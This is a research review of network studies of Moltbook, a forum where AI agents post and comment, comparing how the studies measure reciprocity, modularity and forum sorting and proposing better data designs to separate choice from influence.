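Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums called submolts, while humans are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), owners configure them through text files that are kept on private machines and that Moltbook cannot read. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and likens the agent to a "programmable persona".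 Some owners probably give their agents much more freedom than others.

The platform also directs the agents. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that an agent with Moltbook installed fetches a checklist from the platform's server every 30 minutes and works through it. A redesign of the checklist after 1 March halved daily posts. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Thousands of agents can therefore change their behaviour at once without influencing one another, which makes the checklist an extreme form of shared environment.

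People also used accounts more directly. *When Agents Talk* describes humans who ran spam campaigns after bypassing the check meant to admit only agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats irregular intervals between posts as a sign of a human operator and regular ones as a sign of automation. It traces most of the posts that made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and the founding of religions, to accounts with strong signs of human prompting.

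An outage gave some support to this method. After a security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, irregular accounts made up 87.7% of authors in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. One would expect this if automated agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and log them in again.

But irregular timing alone does not show that a person wrote a post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting at the end of their data. These accounts typically acted every few minutes or faster, which suggests scripts that run in bursts. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) sensibly treat the platform as a hybrid of humans and AI.

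### One platform, several networks

Researchers mapped Moltbook within days of its launch. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used data up to 4 February, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) used data up to 8 February. Two later sources are a small sample in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) and a public dataset, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026).

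In the table, reciprocity is the share of one-way links that the other agent returns. The number of agents for Ting and colleagues follows from the density and average number of links they report.

| Study | What counts as a link | Agents | Communities | Modularity | Mean path length | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Comment or reply | 5,981 | 14 | 0.303 | 2.91 | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Comment or reply | 22,021 | 18 or 109 | – | 2.39 | 12.9% |
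| Price and colleagues | Comment on a post | 14,067 | 56 | 0.299 | – | 1.0% |
| Price and colleagues | Posts in the same forum | 9,999 | 79 | 0.653 | – | – |
| Ting and colleagues | Interaction in a small sample | About 380 | – | 0.352 | 3.44 | – |
| *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* | Reply | 18,881 | 15 | – | – | 1,774 mutual pairs |

The number of communities is not very informative by itself because it can depend on the algorithm used to detect them. Li, Ma and colleagues found 18 communities with one algorithm and 109 with another in the same network.

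Reciprocity differs between the studies partly because the researchers had different data. If one agent comments on another's post and the poster replies to the comment, Holtz counts a mutual link. Price and colleagues do not, because their data contained only direct comments on posts, and at most 100 per post. They call their figure a lower bound. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% reciprocity over the first 40 days, although they too missed some nested replies. They cite 22–60% for human platforms. On Chirper.ai, 42.8% of follow links were mutual, but following takes one action and no conversation.

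The largest component held over 97% of agents in Holtz's network. Hou and Ji found that the largest component's share on 2 February closely matched that of a null model that kept each agent's number of links but shuffled the partners. Agents' activity levels are therefore enough to explain why nearly all agents were connected, whatever their preferences.

A reply network of this kind is also poorly suited to detecting fragmentation. Once an agent has replied to another, the link stays in the data even if the two never interact again, as in the growth models where agents never drop links. Two camps that stopped replying to each other in the second week would still look connected at the end of the month. Comparing networks built from each week's replies would reveal the split.

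Short paths can also depend on very few accounts. One agent in the network of Li, Ma and colleagues had 16,879 links. If nearly all of these led to different agents, that agent alone would put more than half of all pairs within two steps of each other.

None of these figures measures homophily. Holtz and Li, Ma and colleagues report negative assortativity by number of links, which means that well-connected agents mostly interacted with poorly connected ones. It doesn't show whether agents preferred others who shared a topic, a base model or an opinion.

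### Is a modularity of 0.352 weak?

Ting and colleagues interpreted their modularity of 0.352 as a relatively weak division into communities, although it is higher than Holtz's value for a much larger network. Hou and Ji concluded that Moltbook was strongly modular, because its modularity was substantially higher than in their shuffled networks. The two interpretations differ mainly because Ting and colleagues did not compare their value with a null model.

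The comparison matters because sparse networks score high by chance. In a random network, the best division that an algorithm can find has a modularity of roughly

0.97 / √k

where k is the average number of links per agent. Holtz's agents average about 21 links, which gives 0.21 by chance, so 0.303 is clearly higher. Ting and colleagues report an average of 4.2, which gives 0.48 (or 0.34 if their average counts each link at only one end). Their 0.352 may therefore be no higher than chance, although it is the larger of the two values. The approximation assumes evenly spread links, which Moltbook doesn't have, so a firm answer would require shuffled copies of each network.

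The amount of data affects the result in the same way. A longer period or a more complete collection adds links between the same agents, which shortens paths and lowers the modularity expected by chance. Ting and colleagues had 3,050 posts from a platform with more than a million. Their network had five components, but the missing posts could have contained links joining them. When they took the direction of links into account, they found 366 components among about 380 agents, so hardly any agents could reach each other.

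The definition of a link makes an even bigger difference. When Price and colleagues linked all agents who had posted in the same forum, they got about 32 million links among 10,191 agents. A single forum with 8,000 members would produce about that many. They kept the strongest tenth of these links and got a modularity of 0.653. After they removed every forum with more than 100 members, 804 agents remained and modularity was 0.90.

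Such high values result largely from how the network is constructed. Linking everyone in a forum turns each small forum into a fully connected group, and few links lead out of the group because 88% of agents posted in only one forum. Two agents can also share a forum without ever reading each other's posts. In the comment network, by contrast, 70% of links ran between communities.

Price and colleagues also calculated modularity by subtracting twice the share of links expected by chance (S − 2C instead of the usual S − C), which favours smaller communities. The same division would have scored higher with the usual formula, so their 0.299 cannot be compared directly with Holtz's 0.303.

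### Do the links carry information?

A link in these networks means that one agent addressed a comment to another. The other agent may not have read it, and the comment may have had nothing to do with the post. In the first days, 93.5% of comments received no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, over 40 days, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply.

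The content of comments is better evidence than whether they were answered, because an unanswered comment may still have had readers, as most posts on human platforms do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments and the posts they answered shared only about 3.2% of their combined vocabulary. Holtz found an average of 4.1% for random pairs of distinct messages. The two studies may have processed words differently, but there is no sign here that comments were more related to their posts than to other messages on the site. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases.

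Copied messages are harder to interpret. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. One of them, a cryptocurrency advertisement, appeared 2,050 times. The duplicates could be contagion, with agents repeating what they read, or one operator could have posted the same text from many accounts. The second explanation seems more likely for much of the copying, because language models usually reword what they pass on, and Holtz found very few near-copies.

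Path lengths of two to three links therefore mean that a message could get from one account to another in two or three steps, but they don't show that messages actually do. Theory suggests that if agents rarely pass on what they hear, news spreads as if most links were missing. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that direct interaction did not make agents' posts more alike, and that no account remained a central influence for long.

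### Sorting into forums before and after Meta's purchase

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, and two studies include data from after the purchase. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 active forums from late January to 6 May, leaving out the general forum, which almost every agent had used. The vocabularies of different forums grew about a third further apart on the study's measure. Posts became significantly more alike within 12 forums and less alike within eight.

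Li, Han and colleagues then examined whether agents had adapted to their forums. Agents who stayed a long time did not become more alike, but newcomers' first posts were already closer to their forum's typical content than to that of another forum chosen at random. Agents who fitted in also stayed active longer. They conclude that forums became distinct because of which agents joined and which stayed.

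This is the opposite of the growing similarity on Chirper.ai. One possible reason is that Chirper.ai agents always have a memory of their past actions, while memory files on Moltbook are optional. The methods also differ. Li, Han and colleagues followed the same agents over time, which avoids mistaking a change in membership for a change in behaviour.

One weakness in the evidence for attraction is that an agent posting in a cryptocurrency forum will write about cryptocurrency whatever its usual interests. Its first post may show only that it recognized the forum's topic from its name. Its earlier posts elsewhere on the platform would be a better test of whether it resembled the forum's members before it joined.

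Agents may not sort well by interest. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. Li, Ma and colleagues had found clear specialization in some of the largest forums during the first week. In the philosophy forum, for example, 73% of posts were about consciousness and identity. Sorting may therefore have been limited to a few popular subjects.

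*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) has the longest record, with 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July. It compares Moltbook with Reddit in the first half of 2008, when Reddit users had just gained the ability to create communities. Moltbook's forums were less distinct from one another than Reddit's, and their content drifted away from their names. This is compatible with the growing differences in vocabulary, since a forum can develop its own way of writing without sticking to its subject.

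One-way exchanges still dominated the comment network. Only a quarter of the agents had ever written a comment, compared with 41% of the early Reddit users, so most agents had no outgoing links. Both long-running studies pool data from before and after the purchase, so they cannot show whether Meta changed anything. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* sorts its data by date and would allow such a comparison, but it is far from complete. The version that Li, Han and colleagues used had 1.7 million comments up to May, while Zerhoudi and colleagues had already retrieved 6.7 million by 9 March.

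### Data that would separate choice from influence

It is hard to know which traits to record for people, but an AI agent's relevant traits are largely written down: its base model, configuration files, memory and the text it has just read. Logging all of these for every action would remove much of the uncertainty, especially if the log also marked what the owner had typed. On Moltbook, however, the necessary files are on thousands of private machines.

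If owners agreed to share their agents' saved states, researchers could run a stronger test. They could start two copies of an agent from the same state, show only one a contact's message, and compare what the copies write next. Repeated runs would average out the randomness in the model's answers. Fadel and colleagues did something similar in the laboratory when they ran the same agents alone and in groups.

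Without seeing any private files, a platform could also randomly vary which posts appear in each agent's feed and check whether agents then write more about what they saw. To study choice, it could show agents randomly selected accounts and record which ones they follow. Chirper.ai could run both tests, because its agents can follow and unfollow. On Moltbook, researchers have had to rely mostly on comments, because the data available to Holtz gave each agent's number of followers but not who those followers were.
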